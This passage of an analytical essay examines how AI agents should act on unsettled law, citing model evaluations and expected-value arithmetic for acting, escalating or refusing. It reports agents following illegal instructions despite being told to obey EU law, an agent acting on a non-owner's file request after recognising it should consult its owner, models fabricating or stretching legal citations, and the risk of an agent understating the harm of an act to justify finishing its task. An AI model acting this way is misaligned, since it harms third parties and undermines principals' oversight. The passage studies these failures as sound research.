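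Weighing theories also makes the agent's decision harder to explain. Cox (2025) argues in *Super-Dicta* that a conscientious judge who lacks certainty will often decide cases for reasons other than those she gives. An agent could do better by also recording how confident it was in each theory and what decided the outcome.

### A panel of AI interpreters

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* reports an experiment on how much the method of interpretation matters when AI models interpret rules. The researchers began with an anecdote in which GPT-4 played an elevator controller bound by Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. After an earlier passenger mentioned a lockdown over a deadly virus, a couple asked for the lobby, and the model locked them in the elevator. Under a narrower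 reading of the same law, the model would have let them out.

For the main study, the researchers took 56 principles that Anthropic had published for training its Claude models and reworded them as rules. They drew 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT. Five openly available models, two made by Alibaba, two by Google and one by Meta, then judged whether the chatbot's replies complied with a rule. The researchers measured disagreement by entropy. If a share *p* of the panel answers yes, the entropy is

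*D = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)*.

It is 0 when the panel is unanimous, about 0.72 when it splits four to one, and about 0.97 when it splits three to two.

In an initial run on 1,000 scenarios, at least one model dissented in more than half of the scenarios for 20 of the 56 rules. For two rules, one of which required a reply to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one model dissented in more than 85 percent. These rules are much vaguer than most statutes, so the figures don't show how often models would disagree about real law.

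The researchers then tried two ways of reducing the disagreement. The first was to keep the rule unchanged and tell every model how to interpret it. They wrote twelve instructions: a narrow reading modelled on textualism, a broad one modelled on purposivism, and ten based on canons. They tested these on the five rules with the most disagreement, using all 5,000 scenarios. Models that received no instruction disagreed the most or nearly the most on every rule. Many of the instructions reduced disagreement on a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so on the rule about humanity's benefit.

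The other way was to rewrite the rule. A single model played twelve interpreters by following each instruction in turn, and a smaller model proposed new wordings to bring the twelve closer together. The researchers did this both by repeated prompting and by training the smaller model, which they rewarded for agreement and penalised for large edits. On the five rules they chose, average entropy fell from 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10 on scenarios the smaller model hadn't seen. That is a bigger improvement than the instructions achieved, but the two tests used different rules and panels, so they don't show which approach is better.

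Lower disagreement doesn't mean the answers are more often correct. A panel that always answered yes would have an entropy of zero. The five models could nearly all agree when told to read narrowly, then nearly all agree on the opposite answer when told to read broadly. The panel is also less varied than a group of five human lawyers, since four of its members come from two companies. A panel that applied a dictionary to Yates's fish might well have unanimously chosen the reading the Supreme Court rejected.

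Rewriting a rule can also make it easier to apply by changing what it requires. One original rule required replies to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, while its replacement only forbids them to "promote or condone" them. A reply that mentions slavery without comment might break the original rule but satisfies the replacement. Most of the seven people who compared the chosen wordings saw no substantial change in meaning, but the researchers acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee a match with what the rulemaker intended. Agencies and legislatures could use the method to find vague wording before they enact it, but an AI agent can't, because it has to obey the statute as it stands.

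The experiment is more useful to an agent as a warning system. Changing the instruction often changed a model's answer even though the rule and the conversation stayed the same, as one would expect if the doubt is about method. An agent could easily run the same test on a statute. In a smaller trial with one model, three or four of the twelve instructions accounted for most of the disagreement.

When the models weren't told which method of interpretation to use, and the narrow and broad readings led to opposite answers, all five on average favored the broad reading, though they leaned toward the narrow one on a few rules. Newer models may lean differently, but a developer that doesn't specify a method shouldn't assume that its agent has no default.

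### Choosing the method in the open

Participants at the workshop that O'Keefe and colleagues summarised asked whether a law-following agent should be a textualist or a purposivist. The report gives no answer, but it says developers must make explicit design decisions about interpretation and values. In the lender's case, the textualist agent favours the lender and the purposivist one favours the borrower, so choosing between them is partly a choice of values.

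There are good arguments for following a statute's text and for following its purpose that apply specially to agents. Legislators voted for the words, and an unelected agent has little business deciding what they really intended. Language models have also learned ordinary usage well. Kieffaber (2026) quotes Judge Kevin Newsom, who suggested in 2024 that judges who care about ordinary meaning should consider whether AI models might inform their reading. But a capable agent can search a statute for loopholes far more thoroughly than a person can, and if it reads only the words, it will find gaps that no legislature foresaw. The statute's purpose is one of the few things that would stop it from using them.

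In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) argues that AI models already act much like judges. Judges look for the pattern in earlier cases, much as models look for the pattern in their training data. When several rules fit the earlier cases equally well, a judge has to choose among them on grounds such as justice or policy. A model in the same position will also rely on some set of values, and Caputo asks whose they should be. He connects training models on written principles with Dworkin's view that moral principles are part of the law, and training them on examples with Cass Sunstein's account of law as reasoning by analogy.

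The comparison with judges explains the problem better than it justifies what agents do about it, because an agent lacks a judge's authority and so has less right to act on its own idea of justice.

Sunstein's approach suggests a practical way forward, because people who disagree about theories often agree about cases. A developer could publish a few hundred worked examples, including ones about hospital debts and undersized fish, and have its agent reason from the closest one. Lawyers and the public could object to particular results without first settling the debate about textualism. The examples would help less when a case resembles two of them equally, so the developer would still need to announce a fallback method. The principal shouldn't be able to switch that method from task to task, just as it shouldn't be able to switch between readings of the same phrase.

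## What tests show about models facing unclear law

Publishing a method of interpretation helps only if the agent can apply it well. The four policies also depend on the agent's skill at noticing legal doubt, forecasting rulings, stopping in time, and telling a defensible reading from an indefensible one. Researchers have tested language models, the AI systems behind most current agents, on something close to each of these skills, but hardly ever on unsettled law itself.

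### Noticing a missing fact

*Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice when they can't decide a legal question about unemployment benefits. The researchers worked with Colorado's labour department, which gave them the guidance it uses to train its claims officers. They wrote 250 questions and left essential facts out of 56 percent of them, so that the right answer to those was "inconclusive". In one of these, an employer fires a worker for using a drug at work without a prescription. The law sets five requirements for such a case, and the question includes the facts for only four.

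Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT 5.2 and Google's NotebookLM all received the relevant law and guidance. With an ordinary prompt, they answered 84 to 90 percent of the complete cases correctly but identified only 8 to 30 percent of the incomplete cases as incomplete. Sonnet 4.5 denied benefits in 94 of 139 incomplete cases, although none of them contained a disqualifying fact. When one fact was missing, Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM identified the gap 7 percent of the time.

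Detailed instructions, including one to withhold a decision when information was missing, raised GPT 5.2's recognition of incomplete cases from 30 to 90 percent, but its accuracy on complete cases fell from 85 to 68 percent because it became more hesitant about everything. Afane and colleagues did better by dividing the work among three agents running on Sonnet 4.5. One listed what the law and the guidance required, another checked each item against the facts, and a third reviewed the result. This arrangement was right on 89 percent of both kinds of case. When the researchers merged the checker and the reviewer, recognition of incomplete cases fell to 70 percent, which supports having a separate system judge whether a question is open.

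Missing facts are a different problem from unclear law. A Colorado claims officer who lacks a fact can phone the employer, but a call won't tell her what an ambiguous statute means. The checklist works partly because the state's guidance lists the facts that matter, whereas nobody publishes an official list of statutory phrases that courts might read in two ways. Afane and colleagues draw the same distinction. They say that real cases also involve disputes over whether a fact is legally relevant, which they didn't test.

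### Noticing that no precedent fits

A new legal question often has no precedent on point, so an agent should be able to recognise when none of the cases it has found settles the matter. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested a similar ability using excerpts from US court opinions in which a judge cites a case and describes its holding, the point of law it decided. The description is removed, and the model has to pick it from five candidates. Demir added "none of these" as an option to every item, and in 1,670 of the 5,314 items he replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case.

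Six text-generating models often picked a holding on test items where none was right. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so on 38 percent of those items, GPT-6 Luna on 67 percent, Claude Haiku 5.5 on 81 percent, and GPT-4o-mini, a much older model, on 86 percent. These are mostly small, cheap models, and Demir ran them with little or no reasoning, so the companies' strongest models might do better. But he cites research in which training models to reason sometimes made them worse at abstaining. An agent that picks a holding when none is right would treat a new question as settled by whichever old case looked most like it.

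Each of these items has a correct holding, which Demir removed from the answer choices, whereas a new legal question has no holding to find. A model that can't reject four or five wrong answers will probably also struggle to recognise an open question, but rejecting them doesn't show that a model can recognise one.

### Whether a model's confidence means anything

An agent following the prediction policy needs reliable probabilities. If its limit is a 10 percent chance of illegality, about one in ten of the acts it rates at 10 percent should turn out to be illegal. Researchers call a model calibrated when its stated probabilities match the actual frequencies.

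Demir also tested four "decision models", a new kind of system that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. Jev, from the company TypeSafe, picked a wrong holding in 30 percent of the items where none was right, the lowest rate in the study, but it also rejected the correct holding in 26 percent of the items that had one. Its probabilities were more useful than its answers, differing from its actual success rate by an average of about 6 percentage points across all items. When a random item with a correct holding was compared with a random item without one, the four models gave "none of these" a higher probability on the item without one 73 to 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

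Demir thinks the lawyer or firm using a research tool, not the company selling it, should choose how cautious the tool is. That makes sense when the lawyer will have to explain a bad citation to a judge, but it makes less sense for the lender's agent, because the borrower bears the risk.

A second model can also catch errors. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave a wrong holding in 18.4 percent of a large subset of the items. When Demir accepted its answer only if Perplexity's decision model agreed, that share fell to 9.4 percent, but the share of items sent to a person unnecessarily rose from 3.0 to 12.7 percent. That is roughly one needless review for each wrong holding avoided. A company should accept that many extra reviews before its agent destroys evidence, but perhaps not before it deletes a customer's purchase records.

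A model that is well calibrated on citations may not be well calibrated on open questions of law. Demir cites one recent study in which rewording a question changed how well decision models were calibrated, and another in which Jev could remain confident without any information relevant to the answer.

### Forecasting rulings without knowing the result

Researchers usually test legal forecasting on cases that courts have already decided, so a model may score well because its training data covered the ruling or because the case description gives away the result.

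Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, measured the second kind of leak in 33,158 claims before the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. The facts came from summaries of the tribunal's judgments, and judges write their judgments after deciding who wins. The researchers identified 200 phrases that seemed to reveal the outcome, such as "respondents failed to", among the 5,000 three-word phrases that a simple model used. A model trained on only those 200 phrases outperformed PhD students specialising in employment law who had read the same summaries.

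When the researchers removed the 200 phrases before training, performance hardly dropped, and they conclude that the summaries also contain a real predictive signal. That conclusion may be too hopeful. They used an AI model to identify the phrases, and a law professor who checked a sample of 30 agreed with the model's classification only 53 percent of the time, so other giveaways probably survived. The judge's choice of which facts to mention can also hint at the result, and removing phrases would not prevent that. An agent that has to decide before it acts would be working from its principal's account of the facts, not a judge's.

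Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, looked for leaks in a model's reasoning instead. They asked Qwen3.5-35B, an open model from Alibaba, for the probability that the party bringing the appeal would win in each of 100 recent US Supreme Court cases, using only information from before the decision. They split the model's explanation into single claims, dated them, and measured each claim's influence by rerunning the forecast with different sets of claims hidden. The leakage rate is the share of total influence from claims dated after the cut-off. If three claims have influences of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, and one of the 0.05 claims is dated after the cut-off, the rate is 25 percent.

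When the model could search the web with a date filter, the leakage rate was 32.5 percent, because pages with wrong dates or later edits let in later information. A system that checked each claim and replaced the leaked ones cut the rate to 5.9 percent, while the forecasting score fell only from 0.835 to 0.818. From this small drop, Zhang and colleagues infer that Supreme Court rulings depend mostly on older material such as statutes and precedent. Leaked pages can't have revealed the outcome very often, since a model that knew the results would have scored close to 1.

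The score itself is less impressive than it looks, because it isn't the share of correct forecasts. For each case it is

*1 − (p − y)²*,

where *p* is the forecast probability and *y* is 1 if the party that appealed won and 0 if it lost. A forecaster who answered 50 percent every time would earn 0.75. That party has won about two-thirds of Supreme Court cases in most recent terms, and if the sample was typical, answering 67 percent every time would earn about 0.78. So the model showed some skill, but not much. It also made its forecasts after the lawyers had filed their briefs and argued the case, whereas an agent usually has to act years before that, if there is ever a case at all.

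Predictions matter most on questions that divide judges. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, tested models on 500 cases in which a US appeals court had split two to one. They summarised the facts and both sides' best arguments, and changed the names so that models wouldn't recognise the case. GPT-4o picked the winning side 54 percent of the time, Claude 3.5 53 percent and Gemini 1.5 46 percent, all close to chance. A dissent is one of the few objective signs that a question was open, so of these tests, this one comes closest to forecasting unsettled law. But the summaries presented both sides as equally strong, which removed a clue that a real agent might have, and the models date from 2024, so current ones may well do better.

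The three models agreed with one another in 70 to 79 percent of answers, far more often than they agreed with the courts. When several models agree on a reading, the reason may only be that they learned from similar texts. That weakens the proposal to detect doubt by asking several models and looking for disagreement.

Models have done better at imitating ordinary people's judgments of what is reasonable. O'Keefe and colleagues describe a study of negligence in which jurors gave more weight to how common a precaution was than to whether it was worth its cost, and language models did the same. This similarity could help an agent guess whether a jury would blame a shop for not salting its steps. The study is weak evidence about how judges will read a statute, and other comparisons found that models' judgments sometimes differ from people's.

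### Getting a different answer to the same question

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also asked each model every question 20 times in identical words, using the settings that should make its answers most consistent. Claude 3.5 changed its answer about who should win at least once on 11 percent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43 percent and Gemini 1.5 on 50 percent. A legal expert who read pairs of opposite answers found nothing unsound in the analysis on either side. The answers differed only in how much weight they gave each argument.

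Sound analyses of an unsettled question can reach opposite conclusions, but an agent that asks itself the question several times, treating a change of answer as a warning, would often get no warning. Every question in the set had divided a panel of judges, yet Claude 3.5 gave the same answer all 20 times on 89 percent of them. Only 24 of the 500 questions led all three models to change their answers.

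When an agent's answers vary between runs, a principal can also keep rerunning the agent until it gives the answer they want. If the agent approves a doubtful act in 30 percent of runs, a principal who tries five times has an 83 percent chance of at least one approval, unless the first refusal is final.

Changing a model's instructions can also reverse its answer, as the experiment on AI interpreters showed. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) argues that training on huge amounts of text doesn't prepare a language model to judge the ordinary meaning of legal language, the skill a textualist agent would depend on.

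Models also respond to how well somebody argues. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 split decisions from appeals courts in the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models acted as advocates and together wrote 1,200 arguments. Twenty model configurations acted as judges, each reading one argument for each side. Because the researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, each advocate should have won about half its cases if only the merits mattered.

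On average, the stronger advocate in a pair won 58 to 70 percent of the time, depending on the judge. In the most unequal pair, the stronger advocate won roughly 70 percent of the time when GPT-5.1 was the judge and about 90 percent when one of DeepSeek's models was. Some of this influence is desirable, because a judge should respond to good arguments. Suttle and Lillis warn that a model can look steady because it can't tell a strong argument from a weak one, and they found signs of this in some models.

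An agent mid-task is in a worse position than these judges, because normally only its principal argues. A lender that wants to share hospital debts can hand its agent a polished memo, while the borrower doesn't know anyone is discussing her records. The agent could write the borrower's side itself, but it should put the same effort into both arguments. If it writes her a weak one, she will probably lose for the same reason the weaker advocates did.

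### Refusing when the instructions conflict

An agent may know the law and still break it. The Aithos Foundation (2026), in *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to*, put models into simulated businesses where they could send emails, manage customer records and make phone calls. The models received instructions that would often have been fine elsewhere, but following them in that setting would break the EU's AI Act or its data-protection law. In one scenario, an executive tells an assistant to book a dental appointment and hide from the receptionist that it is an AI. Other AI models judged whether the agent broke the law, and a compliance lawyer helped the researchers correct mistakes in those judgments.

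On average, the agents acted lawfully in 31 percent of runs. That rose to 44 percent when they were told which jurisdiction they were in, instructed to follow EU law, and given the text of the statutes and worked examples of the breaches in the test. The best model reached about 70 percent, and no model with openly available weights got above 39 percent.

Commenters on the post objected that its title suggests agents broke the law on their own initiative, when the business had told them both to do the illegal thing and to obey the law. That is a fair criticism of the title, but conflicting instructions are realistic, since a company's lawyers may write the general rules and its marketing department the daily tasks. The test is also relevant because a law-following agent is supposed to refuse illegal orders, and most of today's models couldn't be such an agent, at least when the only safeguard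 is a prompt.

None of the scenarios tests unsettled law. But an agent that breaks a rule after reading it and an example of the breach is unlikely to follow a rule that may not apply. This is a serious problem for any developer who hopes to get an agent to follow one of the four policies by describing it in the agent's instructions.

Training may work better than instructions. In a second study, the Aithos Foundation checked the same kind of runs against the model makers' usage policies. Claude Opus 4.8 broke its maker's policies in 2 percent of runs and Grok 4.3 in 79 percent, and nine of the 16 models did so in most runs. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI, the only two of these companies to have published rules for how their models themselves should behave, broke their makers' usage policies least often. These figures are rougher than the legal ones because the policies are vague and no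 lawyer corrected the AI judges.

An agent may work out that it should ask and still not ask. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, describes a case from another research team in which someone other than an agent's owner asked it to do something with files. The agent recognised that it should consult its owner first, but carried out the request anyway. One case can't show how common this is, but it shows why a test may overstate a model's safety if it only checks whether the model says it should stop.

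### Keeping to readings that a lawyer could defend

An agent that lets its principal choose among readings of the law has to support each one with real authority. Models still invent authority or stretch it. Demir cites a public database that listed 2,203 court matters involving AI errors by October 2026. In 933 of them, someone cited a real source for a proposition it didn't support. This error is harder for a principal to spot than a made-up case, because she will find the source when she looks for it.

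The database can't be used to calculate an error rate, because it counts only errors that came to light in court and nobody knows how many filings used AI without trouble. Demir also cites a benchmark across eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of false citations didn't consistently fall, and GPT-5.1 did worse than the best GPT-4o release from mid-2024. In another study he mentions, researchers told models to stop if an argument had no factual basis, and most of them wrote the argument anyway. An agent that behaved this way would nearly always find its principal a reading of the law that permits what she wants.

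### What nobody seems to have measured

No published test appears to ask whether a model can tell that courts disagree about a question, or that none has ruled on it. This gap matters most for the cautious-reading policy, because recognising unsettled law is the only legal skill that policy needs. A useful test could start from the Congressional Research Service's list of 97 open circuit splits. For each split, researchers would ask about a person in a circuit that has ruled and about the same person in one that hasn't, so an agent couldn't pass by calling every question unsettled. New questions would be harder to include, since researchers would need practising lawyers to say which are open.

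The lack of calibration tests on unsettled legal questions weakens the prediction policy most. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that a legal benchmark can leak into later models' training data, and that a score from one jurisdiction may not hold in another. Researchers could avoid the leak by recording forecasts on pending appeals and checking them against the eventual rulings. The forecasts should use only information known before the dispute began. This method still can't test the agent's forecasts on questions that never reach a court.

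The escalation policy still needs a test in which an agent is halfway through a profitable task, nobody has mentioned the law, and the next step is legally doubtful. The Colorado questions asked for a verdict and the EU scenarios contained an illegal order, so neither shows whether an agent would stop on its own. The test should also record what the agent does if it escalates and nobody replies.

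The principal's-choice policy depends on grading readings by strength, as US tax lawyers do when they separate substantial authority from a merely arguable position. Researchers could give models real tax positions that courts later accepted or rejected, along with the authorities available at the time, and ask for a grade. They should then repeat the test after telling the model which answer its principal wants. If the grades for that answer rise, the preferred outcome is influencing the model's reading of the law, much as it did for Farnsworth's students.

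## The four policies on the same cases

Until somebody runs such tests, arithmetic can show when the choice between policies matters. Suppose an act is worth *B* to the principal, and a court would hold it unlawful with probability *p*, in which case it does harm *H*. Asking a human costs *c* in fees and delay. On average, acting is worth *B − pH*, and refusing is worth 0. If the human always answers correctly, the agent goes ahead only when the act is lawful, so asking is worth *(1 − p)B − c*.

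Let *B* be 10 and *c* be 1. With a 5 percent chance of illegality and a harm of 20, acting is worth 9 and asking is worth 8.5, so the agent should act. With a 40 percent chance and the same harm, acting is worth 2 and asking is worth 5, so it should ask. If the chance stays at 40 percent but the harm is 2,000, acting is worth −790, while asking is still worth 5.

An agent following the cautious-reading policy refuses in all three cases and gets 0, assuming a lawyer could defend the strict reading. An agent following the prediction policy acts in all three, because the act is probably legal in each, and so accepts an expected loss of 790 in the last case. Under the principal's-choice policy, the result depends on how much of the harm the principal expects to pay for. With a harm of 2,000, she gains by going ahead if she expects to pay for less than 1.25 percent of it.

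Acting is better than refusing only when *p* is below *B/H*. The prediction policy's 50 percent threshold is therefore correct only if the harm is twice the benefit, as it is when *H* is 20. When *H* is 2,000, the correct threshold is 0.5 percent. Asking is better than acting when *p* is above *c/(H − B)*, which is 10 percent when *H* is 20 and about 0.05 percent when *H* is 2,000.

### When the human may be wrong

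*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves a similar result for AI agents in general. An agent should hand over a decision when its chance of being wrong exceeds the burden of asking divided by the harm from an error. If an error is four times as bad as asking, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 25 percent. The paper defines the correct answer as whatever the human would have decided, so the human can't be wrong. But the answer to a legal question depends on a court, and the human may misjudge what the court would do.

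Suppose the human is right with probability *q*, whether or not the act is lawful. Asking is then worth

*(1 − p)qB + p(1 − q)(B − H) − c*.

The first part is the gain from lawful acts she approves, and the next is the loss from unlawful acts she approves by mistake.

| Chance of illegality and harm | Refuse | Act | Ask, human always right | Ask, right 90% of the time | Ask, right 70% of the time |
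|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, harm 20 | 0 | 9 | 8.5 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| 40%, harm 20 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 40%, harm 2,000 | 0 | −790 | 5 | −75 | −236 |

With a 40 percent chance of illegality and a harm of 20, asking is better than acting only if the human is right more than 70 percent of the time. Asking a lawyer who knows no more than the agent would be worth only 1, the value of acting minus her fee.

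With a harm of 2,000, the human reviewer has to be right 99.4 percent of the time for asking to beat refusing. Nearly all the damage comes from wrong approvals. If the reviewer never approves an unlawful act but rejects one lawful act in ten, asking is still worth 4.4. So for grave acts, a company needs a reviewer who errs towards refusing.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) studies an AI model that can pass a problem to a stronger model, which is also sometimes wrong. For each percentage point of accuracy the stronger model loses, the confidence below which the weaker one should hand over drops by a point. Shaikh assumes that the stronger model's accuracy doesn't depend on how hard the weaker one finds the problem. That assumption fails for unsettled law, where questions that are hard for an agent are mostly hard for lawyers too, so *q* is lowest just when the agent would ask.

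An agent can also look for the answer itself. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) gives a test for an agent whose human may be unavailable. The agent should search again if the chance of success, multiplied by the fee and waiting time that success would save, exceeds the cost of the search. This test suits the town's rule on keeping bees. On an open question, the chance that another search will find a ruling is close to zero, so the agent should stop searching once it has confirmed that no binding court has decided.

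### What the arithmetic leaves out

If *B* rises to 2,500, an act that is certainly illegal and does 2,000 of harm has a net value of 500, so the formula favours doing it. This treats a legal duty as a price. The law professor Robert Cooter, in *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), distinguished a price, which people pay to do something permitted, from a sanction, which they suffer for doing something forbidden. O'Keefe and colleagues appeal to Hart's idea of the "internal point of view", the attitude of someone who uses rules to guide and judge conduct, whatever the penalty. They think developers can design an agent to behave like such a person even if it has no attitudes. A developer could therefore allow the weighing only when an act is probably legal, so that no benefit could justify an act that is probably a crime.

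Penalties are also a poor measure of harm. Under California's wiretap statute, plaintiffs can recover $5,000 per violation or three times their actual damages, whichever is greater, without having to prove harm, according to Mondaq's *The Chatbot On The Witness Stand*. An agent that used the penalty for *H* could assign the same harm to recording a call about opening hours as to recording one about a cancer diagnosis.

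The formula also leaves out who gains and who loses, as did the earlier sum about the hospital debts. At 40 percent and a harm of 20, the expected loss is 8. Counting that loss twice because it falls on a borrower would lower the total from 2 to −6. The developer has to decide how heavily to count it, and that is a moral choice.

The agent may also estimate *p* badly. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a consistent bias in either direction raises the expected cost. They tested eight models on predictions such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, and found overconfidence in 66 percent of 304 combinations of model and condition. None of the tasks involved law, and most of the models were small or are now old. The models also differed in how readily they asked. GPT-5-mini was as likely to act as to ask at about 53 percent accuracy, and GPT-5-nano at about 91 percent, so a developer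 can't assume that two models from one family are equally cautious.

The arithmetic is least reliable where a mistake would do the most harm. Demir measured an average error of six percentage points for one model on legal citations. When the harm is 2,000, an error of that size changes the expected harm by 120, or twelve times the benefit. Checking whether a claimed risk of one in 2,000 was accurate would also take thousands of court rulings.

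### Four cases

Suppose a user in Ohio asks her agent to buy a kettle from a site that bars agents. The Ninth Circuit's ruling in Perplexity's favour isn't binding there. A dentist in California uses an agent that transcribes calls on its developer's servers. The developer could train models on the recordings but has promised not to, and courts disagree about whether such a developer is an eavesdropper. A user in Lyon asks a chatbot company's agent to erase a chat that an American judge has ordered the company to keep. Finally, a military agent has orders to schedule air strikes that Congress hasn't authorised, after the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit has passed.

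| Case | Cautious reading | Prediction | Escalation | Principal's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle | Refuses, and looks for another shop | Buys, because the only appeals court to rule favoured the shopping agent | Asks before buying | Buys if the user accepts the risk |
| Recorded call | Records only if callers consent | Probably the same, since recent rulings lean towards the stricter test | Doesn't record until someone answers | Records without consent if the dentist prefers the laxer test |
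| Erasure against a US order | Has no permitted option | Expects each court to enforce its own law | Locks the chat away and asks the company's lawyers | Has no lawful reading to offer, unless an exception covers the chat |
| Air strikes | Refuses | Has almost no rulings to go on | Asks government lawyers, who work for the president | Schedules the strikes if the president's reading has support |

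The kettle case matters least, because one purchase does the site almost no harm, though thousands of purchases by copies of the agent do more. A civil suit under the CFAA requires a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, and in *Amazon v. Perplexity* the trial judge found that Amazon had spent well over that responding to Comet (Smith, 2026). Asking every user about every kettle would waste their time, but the developer could ask the site once.

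In the recorded-call case, an agent can ask callers for consent under any of the policies. National Law Review's *Invited Participant or Third-Party Eavesdropper?* reports that in August 2026 a federal judge let wiretap claims proceed against Otter, which makes an AI notetaker. The plaintiffs allege that Otter trains its models on what it records, so the ruling doesn't settle the dentist's case. Some principals will prefer not to tell anyone about the recording. Mondaq's *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, And The Consent Problem* describes a suit against Granola, whose notetaker never announces itself and has notices to other participants turned off by default. An agent that let its principal choose how to read the law would serve such a principal well but disadvantage everyone else on the call.

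In the Lyon case, refusing is worth less than 0, because keeping the chat harms the user who wants it deleted. Only the escalation policy gives the agent something useful to do, since the company's lawyers can go back to the judge.

In the air strikes case, the people who answer want the strikes, so they are unlikely to be right 99.4 percent of the time. The cautious policy at least gives the 60-day limit some effect. The resolution lets the president take up to 30 more days to withdraw troops if their safety requires it, so a cautious agent could help with strikes that protect a withdrawal. Congress could remove the doubt about other strikes by authorising them.

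### Rules that change with the stakes

If the human is right 90 percent of the time, the best choice is to act in the top row of the table of expected values, ask in the middle row and refuse in the bottom row. No single policy does all three, so a developer could combine them.

Under one such rule, the agent would first look for a step that is lawful on every reading and serves the principal nearly as well, such as getting callers' consent. If there were none, it would act on the likelier ruling where a mistake would do only minor, reversible harm, as in the kettle case. Where a larger loss would fall only on the principal, the principal would choose, provided the legal argument for that choice met a minimum strength, as in tax law. Where the harm would be grave or permanent and fall on someone else, the agent would hold back and ask a person with nothing to gain, as it should with the air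 strikes. If holding back could be just as harmful, it would ask at once and take whichever step it could still reverse.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has a simpler mixed rule, under which an agent escalates if its chance of success is too low, the act is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a spending limit. The guide counts purchases as irreversible, so the agent would escalate before buying any kettle, even a returnable one. The spending limit also misses harm to outsiders, since sending a borrower's hospital debts to an insurer costs the lender nothing.

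American courts use a mixed rule when they must act before they know who is right. A plaintiff seeking a preliminary injunction in the Ninth Circuit needn't always show that it will probably win. Smith explains that "serious questions" about the merits can be enough if the balance of hardship tips sharply towards the plaintiff, it would suffer irreparable harm without the order, and the order would serve the public interest. In 1986 Judge Richard Posner, of the appeals court in Chicago, proposed a similar rule, under which a judge should grant the injunction if *P × H₁* exceeds *(1 − P) × H₂*. Here *P* is the plaintiff's chance of winning, *H₁* is the harm to the plaintiff from wrongly refusing the order, and *H₂* is the harm to the defendant from wrongly granting it. Courts can also make the plaintiff post a bond to cover the defendant's losses if the order proves wrong. A developer could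 likewise make a lender set money aside for borrowers before the agent acts on a doubtful reading of the law.

The main objection to mixed rules is that they let the agent judge the stakes. An agent that wants to finish its task can justify an act by deciding that it would do little harm, without having to persuade itself that the act is legal. Suppose an act has a benefit of 10 and a 5 percent chance of being illegal, and the agent puts the harm if it is illegal at 20 when it is really 2,000. The agent will calculate that acting has an expected value of 9, when the correct figure is −90.

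Even judges disagree about stakes. The trial judge in Amazon's suit thought Amazon would suffer irreparable harm without an injunction, and that the public interest and the balance of hardships favoured Amazon. The Ninth Circuit panel thought all three factors favoured Perplexity, and MediaPost quotes its view that an injunction "would impair consumer choice". The panel reached that view partly because it thought Perplexity's conduct was probably lawful, so its estimate of the harm depended partly on its view of the law, and an agent's estimate might too.

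A developer can answer much of this objection with a fixed list of grave acts, such as detaining people and disclosing medical information, that the principal can't change. For government agents, a legislature could write the list. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju have some evidence that agents would apply such a rule well. They trained a small model to weigh the penalty for an error against the penalty for asking. When they gave it the penalties and its likely accuracy, it made the right choice almost every time, even on a kind of task it hadn't trained on. Without the accuracy figure, it used a made-up one, and its score fell to about 84 percent.

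A list of grave acts will always miss some. Few developers would have thought to include cancelling a bank's phone contract, which got Telekom Deutschland into trouble over American sanctions. The agent would have to judge the stakes of unlisted acts itself or treat them all as grave, which would bring back most of the drawbacks of the cautious policy.
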